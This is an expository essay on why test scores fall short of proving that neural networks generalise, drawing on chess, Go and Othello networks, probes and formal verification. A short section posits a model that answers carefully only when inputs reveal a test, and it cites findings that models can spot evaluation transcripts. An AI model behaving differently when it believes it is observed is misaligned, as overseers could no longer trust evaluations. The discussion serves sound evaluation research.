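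When each picture was represented by 16 numbers, only about half the test pictures were inside the hull, so he could check whether being inside it mattered. Distance from the nearest training picture predicted whether the classifier was right much better than being inside the hull did. The classifier was more likely to misclassify a picture that was inside the hull but far from any training picture, and it was usually right about one just outside the hull but close to a training picture. The main exception was the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly and did not follow this pattern for some measures of distance.

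Bonnasse-Gahot is right that the convex hull is the wrong notion of "between", and Balestriero and colleagues are right that no simple appeal to interpolation in pixel space can explain good test scores. But neither result bears much on premise 4. Bonnasse-Gahot measured closeness in coordinates derived from the network's own representation, using test pictures from the same source as the training pictures. In the ground network's coordinate, a cow on sand lies exactly on top of the training camels, yet the network misclassifies it.

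Ord's term "hyperpolation" fits this case better. An affine combination of points is a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 but may be negative. For two points, the affine combinations form the whole line through them, while the convex hull is only the segment between them. Interpolation is predicting inside the convex hull of the training points, extrapolation is predicting outside the hull but within their affine combinations, and hyperpolation is predicting anywhere else.

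The training pictures of cows and camels are at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their affine combinations form the line *a* = *b*. A cow on sand, at (1, −1), is off that line and requires hyperpolation. In linear regression with a constant term, leverage measures how risky an extrapolation is. It is finite for affine combinations of the training points and for no others, so it cannot measure the risk of hyperpolation.

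In Ord's ripple example, one way of continuing beyond the slice that contains the data had a simpler formula, which was a reason to prefer it. Recognising cows by their shape is no simpler than recognising them by the ground they stand on, so a person chooses shape because they know, from outside the data, that cows can walk on sand.

Ord's boundary between hyperpolation and extrapolation is too sharp for real datasets. One training picture of a cow on sand would put the whole plane within the affine combinations of the training data and turn hyperpolation into extrapolation. But that picture would have a leverage of 1, so the regression's only evidence about how the features differ would be a single label. Ord asks whether a few examples just off the slice would help much. In practice, the number of training examples in which the features differ matters more than whether there are any.

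### Evidence that learned features carry over

Many networks do well outside their original setting, which would be surprising if they usually learned the wrong features. BiT learned its features mostly from other pictures before it was trained on ImageNet, yet they worked well there. It was also about twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet and nearly three times as accurate on pixelated pictures. More varied training data could explain this, because two features are less likely to agree on every example, but BiT was also a larger network, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

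Mondorf and colleagues found features in reasoning models that apply across puzzles with very different rules. The models' internal representations grouped puzzles more by the operation involved, such as moving, removing or recolouring an object, than by the broader ideas behind the benchmark, such as "inside and outside". This is evidence of abstraction, but the same models often failed to solve all ten grids of a puzzle, so representing the operation was not enough to apply the rule reliably.

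Networks trained separately also tend to become alike. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small language models trained from different seeds and reports an "astonishing degree of universality" in their large-scale structure. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much such models differ in their next-token probabilities. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. The larger ones then slowly converged again, at a rate that increased with size, but the smaller ones never did.

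Fehlauer and colleagues found that separate training runs agreed more on frequent tokens and grammatical words than on rare tokens and words that carry more of the content. The runs therefore agree most where data are plentiful, which is also where an ordinary test is most informative. Models that behave similarly can still use different mechanisms. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), copies of a 14-million-weight model learned to resolve ambiguous words at much the same pace, but the attention heads (the parts that combine information from different words) that mattered most were in different layers.

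Even perfect agreement among the networks would show only that the data and the training method together determine the result. That is good evidence against underspecification, but poor evidence against a shortcut that all the networks share. If every training picture of a cow shows it on grass, and colour is easier for the architecture to learn than shape, all the networks may learn to identify cows by the grass.

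The remaining evidence comes from test scores. Models with better ordinary accuracy usually do better on shifted test sets too. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set, every model lost accuracy but the ranking hardly changed. BiT beat ResNet-50 on every set in the table above. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports on seven ways of altering a language model's training text. All seven improved prediction of held-out text and raised average accuracy on five other benchmarks above the baseline of 41.0%. The exact ranking of the seven differed between the two measures, which is unsurprising for small models with noisy scores.

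This is consistent with the results for different seeds. A model that is ten points more accurate on ordinary pictures has probably learned better features, which also help on other kinds of pictures. But when the scores of 50 copies differ by only a tenth of a point, they give almost no information about which copies have better features. Ordinary accuracy is therefore useful for telling good models from mediocre ones, but not for choosing among models that score about the same.

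The relationship also needs checking in each new setting. ResNet-50 scores 75.9% on ordinary pictures, 60.7% after a change in brightness and 10.0% with motion blur, and a user could not have worked out the last two scores from the first. Somebody had to test it on pictures of each kind, with new or reused labels. In the genetic example, the ranking on British data was almost useless for other populations.

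### Strong feature learning and good features

If test scores do not determine the representation, common measures of how much the network has learned do not solve the problem, as *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper distinguishes the strength of feature learning, which is how much the representation changes during training, from the quality of the features, which is how much they improve predictions.

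Quality here means the error on new inputs of a kernel method that uses the network's features from before training, minus the network's own error. On staircase functions, the network's error became orders of magnitude lower than the kernel method's after about 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, the two errors were similar up to about 10,000 examples. Learned features can therefore bring a very large advantage, but how large depends on the task.

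Göring and colleagues trained networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. A useful measure of feature quality should distinguish the two, because a network can only memorise shuffled labels. The change in the kernel during training did not distinguish them for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It seemed to distinguish them for staircase functions, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference and left the error on new inputs largely unchanged.

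Another measure is whether a few features each take up their own dimension. In networks trained on 20,000 examples of a staircase function, the last layer showed this pattern when the labels were shuffled but not when they were true. The test loss was 6.4 with shuffled labels, which the network had memorised, and 0.0000002 with true ones. For new inputs from the same source, a held-out test is therefore much better evidence of generalisation than these measures of the representation. For inputs from a different source, a large change in the representation is no reassurance, because learning a shortcut can change it just as much.

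### Inputs that reveal a test

With language models, a test question may also contain signs that it is a test. Suppose a feature *t* is 1 for every test input and 0 in ordinary use. A model that answers carefully only when *t* is 1 will get the same test score as one that always answers carefully. Adding more test questions would not help, because *t* would be 1 for those too.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave language models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

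If test inputs and real inputs came from the same distribution, no method could separate them better than chance. A score of 0.83 therefore shows that the assumption behind Hoeffding's guarantee was false for those transcripts, though not that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. Testers can reduce the problem by drawing their inputs from recorded real use, as long as recording and replaying the inputs doesn't make them distinguishable from live ones.

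## What chess, Go and Othello networks show

Board games allow stricter tests of the five premises than photographs or text do. The rules define legal moves and wins exactly, and in some positions a computer can work out the right answer. Researchers can therefore find out where a network is wrong as well as how often.

### Strong chess from a negligible sample

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network can play chess without search. Nearly all strong chess programs search, meaning they look ahead through possible moves and replies. A network without search has to judge each move from the current board alone.

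The team used 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess in February 2023, containing about 530 million different boards. On each board, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, estimating the chance of winning for the player making it. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years. The team then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. It had 270 million weights. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

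The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was correct.

Memorised boards explain very little of this. Only 133 of the puzzles (1.33%) started from a board in the training set. Even if the network solved all of those, it must also have solved 95.3% of the others. In a second test set, made from 1,000 games played in March 2023, 14.7% of the boards also occurred in training, mostly from the first few moves. Ruoss and colleagues kept them because removing them would have changed the distribution.

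Premise 1 holds for the 530 million training boards, yet the network plays very well. The share of the space covered also does not predict which networks succeed. The larger networks overfitted when trained on only 10,000 games but not when trained on 100,000 or more, although all of these samples cover a negligible share of possible chess positions.

The choice of sample mattered more. The training set listed each board once, however often it came up. A smaller network trained this way solved 83.3% of the puzzles, but it solved only 49.9% when trained on boards in their natural proportions, with common openings repeated many times. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the repeats made the training data less varied.

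The network still has clear weaknesses. In a tournament between programs it was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that labelled its data was rated 2711. Its Lichess rating was also 2299 against mostly other programs, about 600 points lower than against people. Part of this gap may arise because the two groups of players do not share a common scale and because programs do not resign lost games. But chess masters who studied the games found that most losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder.

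Two other faults are unrelated to sample size. The network's only input is the current board, so it cannot detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It also plays indecisively in won positions. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, so they don't favour the faster one, and the network may switch between plans without ever finishing. A network could reproduce these labels perfectly and still fail to win. To fix this, the team had Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, so the program that people played against used some search.

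### Boards that the training games exclude

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how a network handles kinds of boards that are missing from its training data, such as those with three queens a side. They took the training data of Ruoss and colleagues and removed every board on which a side had more pieces of some type than it started with, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These boards, which arise only when a pawn promotes, made up less than half a percent of the data. The researchers then trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's best move. Nothing prevented the network from choosing an illegal move.

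| Boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test boards | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with excluded piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

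Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start of the game and otherwise keeps the usual rules. The last row shows artificial boards that the researchers designed to find out where the network fails.

The network almost always followed the rules in the puzzles with excluded combinations. It made four illegal moves in 1,000, all with a pinned piece, which is one that shields its own king from attack. Its moves were legal on the other 338 boards with a pinned piece.

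The last column is harder to interpret, because in positions with many good moves, such as openings, the network can choose a different move from Stockfish's without playing badly. Puzzles allow the fairest comparison because they have only one good move, and the network did almost as well on puzzles with the excluded pieces as on those without them. It failed on the boards with many knights, where its move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time. White may have close to a hundred legal moves on such a board, so this is not much better than chance.

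High per-move averages also make it hard to see how often a network makes at least one error in a game. In Chess960 games, 99.36% of the network's moves were legal. If its errors were independent, it would play 40 moves without an illegal one in only 77% of games.

Results for playing strength in Chess960 seem to conflict. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but 1539 in Chess960 when it played against programs. On Lichess, the network that Mészáros and colleagues trained was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. However, when it played against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues attribute this to Stockfish searching for a good move in either game, while people, like the network, can't use the openings they have memorised. A Lichess rating compares players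 with one another, so it can stay the same when everyone plays worse.

The network also played Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. It came last, winning 31 of 250 games as White. This failure differs in kind from the one in Chess960, because rearranging the pieces does not change the right answer for any given board, whereas Horde changes the aim of the game. The network's input does not indicate this change, and even complete knowledge of ordinary chess would not be enough to determine how to play.

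### Endgames with known answers

Stockfish's evaluations are estimates, but exact results are known for positions with few pieces. Haque (2021), a master's thesis on chess programs, describes endgame tablebases, databases that give the result of perfect play for every legal position with three to seven pieces, counting the kings.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero and learns by playing against itself. One part of Leela's network, the policy, assigns a probability to each move. A tree search then examines the promising moves more deeply. The researchers counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. In nine types of endgame, they tested every position where such a mistake was possible.

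| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes, network alone | Mistakes, 400 search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against bare king | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against bare king | 20,743 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook against bare king | 24,692 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
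| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Total | 20,687,264 | 47,586 | 714 |

The strong network was wrong in 0.23% of positions without search and in about one in 29,000 with search. A version from early in training was wrong in 10% of positions without search. With search, the strong network made no mistakes in four of the nine endgames, which is a worst-case guarantee for those endgames and those settings.

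Mistakes were more common in rare kinds of position. In the endgame of queen against rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws. The network alone went wrong in about 2% of those, compared with about 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate and found higher error rates in the smaller groups. This fits the idea that networks are least reliable where they have seen the fewest examples. But Haque and colleagues did not count how often each kind of position came up in Leela's training games, so the link to training is still a guess.

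*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) repeated the check with a later release of Leela and a different network. Without search, this network failed to win 0.96% of the winning positions with a queen against a bare king, where the earlier network had made no mistakes. The result of an exhaustive check therefore applies only to the network checked, even if other networks share its design.

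The team also tested a 1% sample of some five-piece endgames. With a queen against a pawn, the network alone spoiled 0.82% of the winning positions. Giving White an extra piece should make winning easier, but the error rate rose to 1.14% with a rook or bishop and 1.04% with a knight. This may be because games usually end before reaching such one-sided positions.

Testing a network on every position in a small region of chess reveals little about how well it handles the rest of the game. In the 20.7 million positions, the game is nearly over and a short search can often reach the end, so they are not representative of chess as a whole. Good results there do not show that the network would do well on boards with 30 pieces, but any mistakes are evidence enough that it has not learned the exact rule for winning at chess.

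Simpler games can be checked more widely. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with those of exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

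In the games the researchers traced on square boards of 9 by 9 and 10 by 10, the program found a winning move whenever there was one. A square board has a simple winning strategy, which is to leave one row and one column of equal length and then copy the opponent's moves. No such rule is known for a board of 10 by 11, and there the program agreed with the solver on only 47% of moves. In Connect Four it agreed on 79% of moves and made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games. The Connect Four solver also scores moves by how quickly they win, so some of these mistakes may just be moves that win more slowly.

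Kong and colleagues then gave the program the solver's best moves as an extra training signal. After this training, it played 60 full games on the 10 by 11 board without a mistake, but it was wrong on six of 35 positions that the researchers reached by random moves. The numbers are small, and the 60 games may have been very similar. Even so, a tester who watched only full games would have concluded that the program had mastered this board, because its good play kept it away from the positions where it fails.

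### Losing to weak opponents

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained only to beat KataGo, which won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings. These opponents play Go badly enough that amateurs can beat them. They beat KataGo by leading it into a type of position that it misjudges.

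In the most effective attack, KataGo ends up with a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late. More search helps, but the attack can still succeed when KataGo examines up to 10 million positions per move.

An experienced Go player on the team also learned the method and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The programs were trained separately, so the fault is not specific to one training run.

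This is the clearest support for premise 5 from board games. Every position in the attack is legal, and KataGo had an outstanding record over an enormous number of games. That record accurately measured its results against opponents who try to play well. Such opponents almost never create these rings, so the record contained hardly any evidence about how KataGo handles them.

Adding the missing examples only partly helped. KataGo's developer began training it on positions from the attack, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes the results. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer then added positions from that attacker and from another that used a different trick. A further attacker used a larger, more elongated ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was examining 65,536 positions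 per move.

The extra training made KataGo harder to beat, as later attackers won less often than the first. But KataGo had apparently learned to recognise the kinds of ring in its new training data without learning the general principle that a ring of stones can die. The same study also tested repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network, but new attackers beat both defences. Go should be a favourable case for defenders, since the rules are fixed and a program can generate as many games as needed.

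Chess programs also have blind spots, though nobody has shown that a weak player can exploit them so reliably. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed problem in which White can force checkmate. Leela had not found the solution after examining 60 million positions. In programs like Leela, the network guides the search, so the search cannot easily correct the network's errors. Here the network gave the correct first move a probability of 7.4% and an incorrect move 15.8%, and 92.5% of the search went to the incorrect move.

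*Impartial Games* (2022) describes chess positions in which the winning move depends on parity, such as whether the number of spare moves is odd or even, and reports that Leela has trouble with them. The theory of learning parities by gradient descent would predict this difficulty, but a few chosen examples cannot show that parity is the cause.

Some errors can be found without a solver. A chess position without pawns or castling rights has the same value after the board is rotated or reflected. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) used this to test Leela on 200,000 artificial positions, and compared its evaluations before and after forced moves on 400,000 positions from real games. Leela gave opposing evaluations to some pairs of equivalent boards, so at least one evaluation in each of those pairs must be wrong, whatever the true value is.

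### Human concepts in chess networks

Researchers can look inside a network for signs that it has learned the right things, instead of testing it on more positions. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from the outputs of one of the network's layers. If a probe can predict from a layer whether a king is safe, that layer contains information about king safety.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues used simple probes to look for a broad range of human chess concepts in AlphaZero's layers. The probes predicted many of these concepts accurately, and showed when in training and in which layers each one appeared. AlphaZero had learned only from games against itself, so it had not copied the concepts from people.

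A successful probe is limited evidence of what a network has learned, because the board itself contains all the information about every concept in chess. Material balance, for example, is a weighted sum of the 768 input numbers, so a probe for it would succeed on the plain input. A successful probe for a harder concept shows that the network has made the concept easier to read off, but not that the network uses it to choose moves or that it remains readable on unusual boards.

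Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested that last point on Ruoss and colleagues' network. They trained probes for six strategic concepts on ordinary positions, then applied them to 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions. With the best type of probe, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre.

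Lomasov and colleagues' conclusion that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than real understanding is stronger than their results support. They describe the drop in accuracy as 10–20%, but the accuracies they list fell by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points. If guessing gives 50%, the best type of probe kept at least two thirds of its advantage over guessing for every concept. There were also only 40 positions for each concept. The probes had not been trained on any Chess960 positions, so some of the loss may come from the probes rather than the network.

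They also found that the concepts were easiest to read in early layers, and that accuracy fell to 50–65% in later ones. They take this to show that the network's thinking becomes alien as it approaches a decision. A more mundane explanation is that later layers only pick a move, which doesn't require keeping the concepts in a readable form.

### Look-ahead in Leela

Experimenters can go beyond probes by changing a network's internal values and observing the effect on its output. Erik Jenner and colleagues did this with Leela's policy network, without its tree search, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They wanted to find out whether the network considers later moves when it chooses the first one.

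Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Researchers ran it on tactical puzzles, replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly different position, and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell. Replacing the numbers for the square the player would move to on their following turn had an unusually large effect, although no piece had yet moved there. The researchers also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A probe could predict the player's move after next, two turns ahead in the best line, with 92% accuracy.

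This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the intervention shows that the network's choice depends on the information. It is less clear that the network looks ahead in general, because the team selected positions that have a single best line and that Leela solves, where look-ahead is most likely to show up. Sceptics have also pointed out that the network may recognise a whole combination, first move and later ones together, as a familiar pattern, as strong human players do. Recognising familiar combinations and working out new ones would look much the same on these puzzles, but only the second would help with a combination unlike any in training. Leela failed on Plaskett's puzzle, so whatever look-ahead it had in 2021 did not extend to that combination.

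### Does an Othello network know the board?

In Othello, players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was lists of moves, such as "F5, D6", without board positions. It learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of about 0.01%.

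They also tested generalisation directly. Othello has four possible first moves. The team removed every game that began with one particular first move from the training data, then tested the network on games that began with that move. The error rate was only about 0.02%. The network cannot have memorised the test games, because that part of the game tree was missing from training. The missing games are mirror images or rotations of games it had seen, but its input is a list of arbitrary symbols that doesn't mark this symmetry.

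Next, the researchers trained probes to read the colour of each square from the Othello network's layers. A probe that was itself a small neural network had an error rate under 2%, while a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, was wrong about 20% of the time. When the researchers altered the Othello network's internal values so that the probe read a different board, its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. The Othello network was therefore using something close to an internal representation of the board to predict moves.

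Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that linear probes work very well on the Othello network if they look for "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". The network represents the board relative to the player to move, so the first linear probes failed because researchers had trained them to find the wrong feature. Here Goodman's problem applies to the researchers' choice of categories rather than the network's, which makes a failed probe poor evidence that a network lacks a concept.

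### Good predictions from an incoherent model

Checking whether a network plays legal moves is a lenient test of whether it represents a game correctly. In Connect Four a move is illegal only if its column is full, so a program that ignored the board and chose columns at random would play legally for most of a game. Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed stricter tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024).

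Their tests compare pairs of move sequences. A network with a coherent model should accept the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same board. If the sequences lead to different boards, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. Both tests can be run without finding a representation of the board inside the network.

The researchers applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through New York, written as lists of turns. The networks nearly always predicted possible turns, and a standard probe suggested that they kept track of the car's location. But they did badly on the new tests. The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions and found many streets that do not exist, some of them physically impossible. Several of the networks could no longer find valid routes to the destination when the researchers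 forced detours, a problem that would not have been noticeable on routes without them.

For Othello, the outcome depended on the training data. A network trained on random games did well on the new tests, while one trained on real tournament games did poorly, although most of its predicted moves were legal. Good players avoid most of the legal moves, so tournament games show less of what the rules allow than random games do. Ruoss and colleagues saw something similar in chess when they removed repeated boards.

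A second study by Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), tested how trained networks learn a new task. The researchers gave each network a little further training on a new quantity that depends on the true state of the game, then looked at its predictions for other positions. A network that had organised its knowledge around the Othello board should have given similar answers for identical boards and been able to tell different boards apart. Instead, the networks tended to give similar answers for boards that allowed the same next moves, even when the discs differed.

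The team did the same with a transformer that had learned to predict planetary orbits very accurately. After further training to predict the forces on the planets, it did not recover Newton's law of gravity. The formulas that best described its predictions made no physical sense and changed from one solar system to the next.

These results are consistent with the earlier Othello probes. A network can contain a readable representation of the board, and that representation can even affect its next move, without the network relying on it when extending its knowledge to a new task. A probe alone therefore cannot validate a representation. Researchers fit and test the probe on a sample too, usually from the same source as the network's training data, so its results also leave untested inputs unchecked. Its accuracy on ordinary boards is no more informative about three queens or a ring of Go stones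 than the network's own test score. A probe is mainly useful for suggesting what the network may be relying on, so that researchers can construct positions where relying on it would cause a mistake.

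## Methods that use more than test samples

A test treats a network as a black box, so claiming more than a low average error requires other information. This can come from the network's weights, knowledge of the task, or assumptions about the behaviour of rare errors.

### Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification means proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated region. The program that searches for the proof, called a verifier, computes what the layers do to the whole region at once instead of running the network on single inputs.

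Suppose a network has one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), whose sum is the output *y*. We want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The crudest method tracks only the range of each unit. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so this method shows only that *y* lies between 0 and 2, which is too weak to prove the property. The bound is loose because *y* could reach 2 only if both units equalled 1, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

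A better method keeps *x* in the formulas. For any *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) equals *z*/2 plus a remainder between 0 and 1/2. The first unit is therefore *x*/2 plus a remainder, and the second is −*x*/2 plus another remainder. Adding them cancels *x* and leaves the two remainders, so *y* lies between 0 and 1. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

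Verifiers do the same with thousands of units. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a common way to store the formulas, as a shape called a zonotope, which tracks the quantities that different units share. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that as a zonotope passes through the layers, weighted sums transform it exactly, while each non-linear unit is approximated by a straight line plus an error interval, like the remainders above. These intervals accumulate, so after many layers the bounds may be too loose to prove anything.

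The verifier can then split the region by the sign of *x*. If *x* is negative, the first unit is 0 and the second is exactly −*x*. If *x* is positive, the first is exactly *x* and the second is 0. Neither half needs a remainder. For networks of such units, splitting always settles the question eventually, but if the signs of *k* units are undecided, the verifier may have to check up to 2^*k* cases.

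Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. It is hard because a small network can encode a logic puzzle. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit max(0, *C* − *A* − *B*) equals 1 if the clause "*A* or *B* or not *C*" is false, and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up one such unit per clause counts the false clauses. Proving that its output is never 0 for inputs of 0 and 1 therefore means proving that no assignment makes every clause true, and nobody knows a fast general method for that.

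Verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* notes. Anything such a verifier proves is true, but it sometimes stops without an answer.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the problem sets.

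| Task | Weights in the network | Numbers that vary in the input | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Recognising pictures (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
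| Generating pictures of a car ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

The largest network entered was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Its problems allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, since the picture generators have up to 68 million weights but only five numbers vary in their input.

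Verifying the aircraft networks can take far less work in practice than in the worst case. Each network has 300 hidden units, so splitting could in theory produce 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, cases. Some of the verification problems originally took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Proving that no error exists is harder than finding one. A deliberately simple competition entry searched for counterexamples by gradient steps and then tried basic bounds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of the winner's total, but proved only 544 properties, 27% of the winner's total.

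A proof can also be wrong because of errors in the program that produced it. The competition recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers for the fourth-placed tool, one for the winner, and none for the runner-up, which the AI coding assistant Claude Code wrote over two months. The organisers include logic puzzles with known answers to catch such errors, and eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers, while computers run the network with rounded ones, so a proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs.

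Guarantees of this kind are mostly unavailable for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to certify that GPT-2, with 124 million weights, would keep the same next token under small changes to the numbers that represent its input. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. It multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor of 2, which the researchers chose because a factor of 1.5 had let through some false certificates. Their evidence that 2 is enough is that 450 checks found no false certificates, so this guarantee also depends partly on sampling.

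### Someone has to state the region and the property

For image classifiers, the region is usually a small neighbourhood of a test picture. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network, trained to be easy to verify, that classifies 83.54% of test pictures correctly. For 66.04% of the test pictures, a verifier proved that the network's answer is correct and stays correct if every colour value changes by at most 2/255. For another network, trained and verified for changes of up to 8/255, the two figures are 57.19% and 35.49%.

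One such proof covers far more pictures than any test could. A change of at most 2/255 leaves up to five possible values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture, so the proof can cover up to 5^3072, or about 10^2147, pictures. But there are about 10^7398 possible pictures of that size, and even 10,000 such proofs would cover at most about 10^-5247 of them. Premise 1 therefore applies to proofs about neighbourhoods as well as to tests.

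The 66.04% is also an average over a test sample, so it estimates how often such a proof could be found for a new picture from the same source. A picture of a cow on sand is not within 2/255 of any picture of a cow on grass, so the network that recognises cows by the ground could pass all of these checks.

Covering such cases requires a different description of the region. In one of the competition's problem sets, a second network generates sheared versions of a handwritten digit, and the task is to prove that the classifier labels them all correctly. The proof covers only what the generator can produce, which may not match the distortions that occur in practice. Another set concerns questions put to chatbots. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the rewordings of that sentence.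 A rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box, and a point inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

Stating the property can be just as hard. No one can write down "the evaluation is correct" for chess, because that would require knowing the value of every position. Weaker properties can be stated, such as that the network chooses a legal move or gives mirrored boards the same evaluation. The competition's new file format can express properties that involve several runs of a network, such as the one about mirrored boards.

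Control systems with few inputs are the most favourable case. In the first row of the table, the region is every state the system can be in, and the property is that the system never leaves the safe states. This is a worst-case guarantee over the entire input space, but it holds only if the equations for the system's motion are right.

### Estimating an average without sampling

Researchers who cannot prove that a network never does something may still be able to calculate how often it does. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post by the Alignment Research Center, sets out a programme for doing so from the network's weights.

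Its main example is a detector that raises an alarm only if three conditions hold at once. The conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million, so the probability of an alarm is 10^-18. Estimating that probability by counting alarms takes about 10^18 samples. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about a million samples, or three million in total, and multiplying the three estimates gives an estimate of the probability of an alarm.

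These figures are only orders of magnitude, because a million samples have a 37% chance of containing no input that meets a given condition. To estimate each probability to within about 10%, a tester would need about 100 million samples per condition. The product would then be accurate to within about 17%, and the tester would still need far fewer samples than for direct testing.

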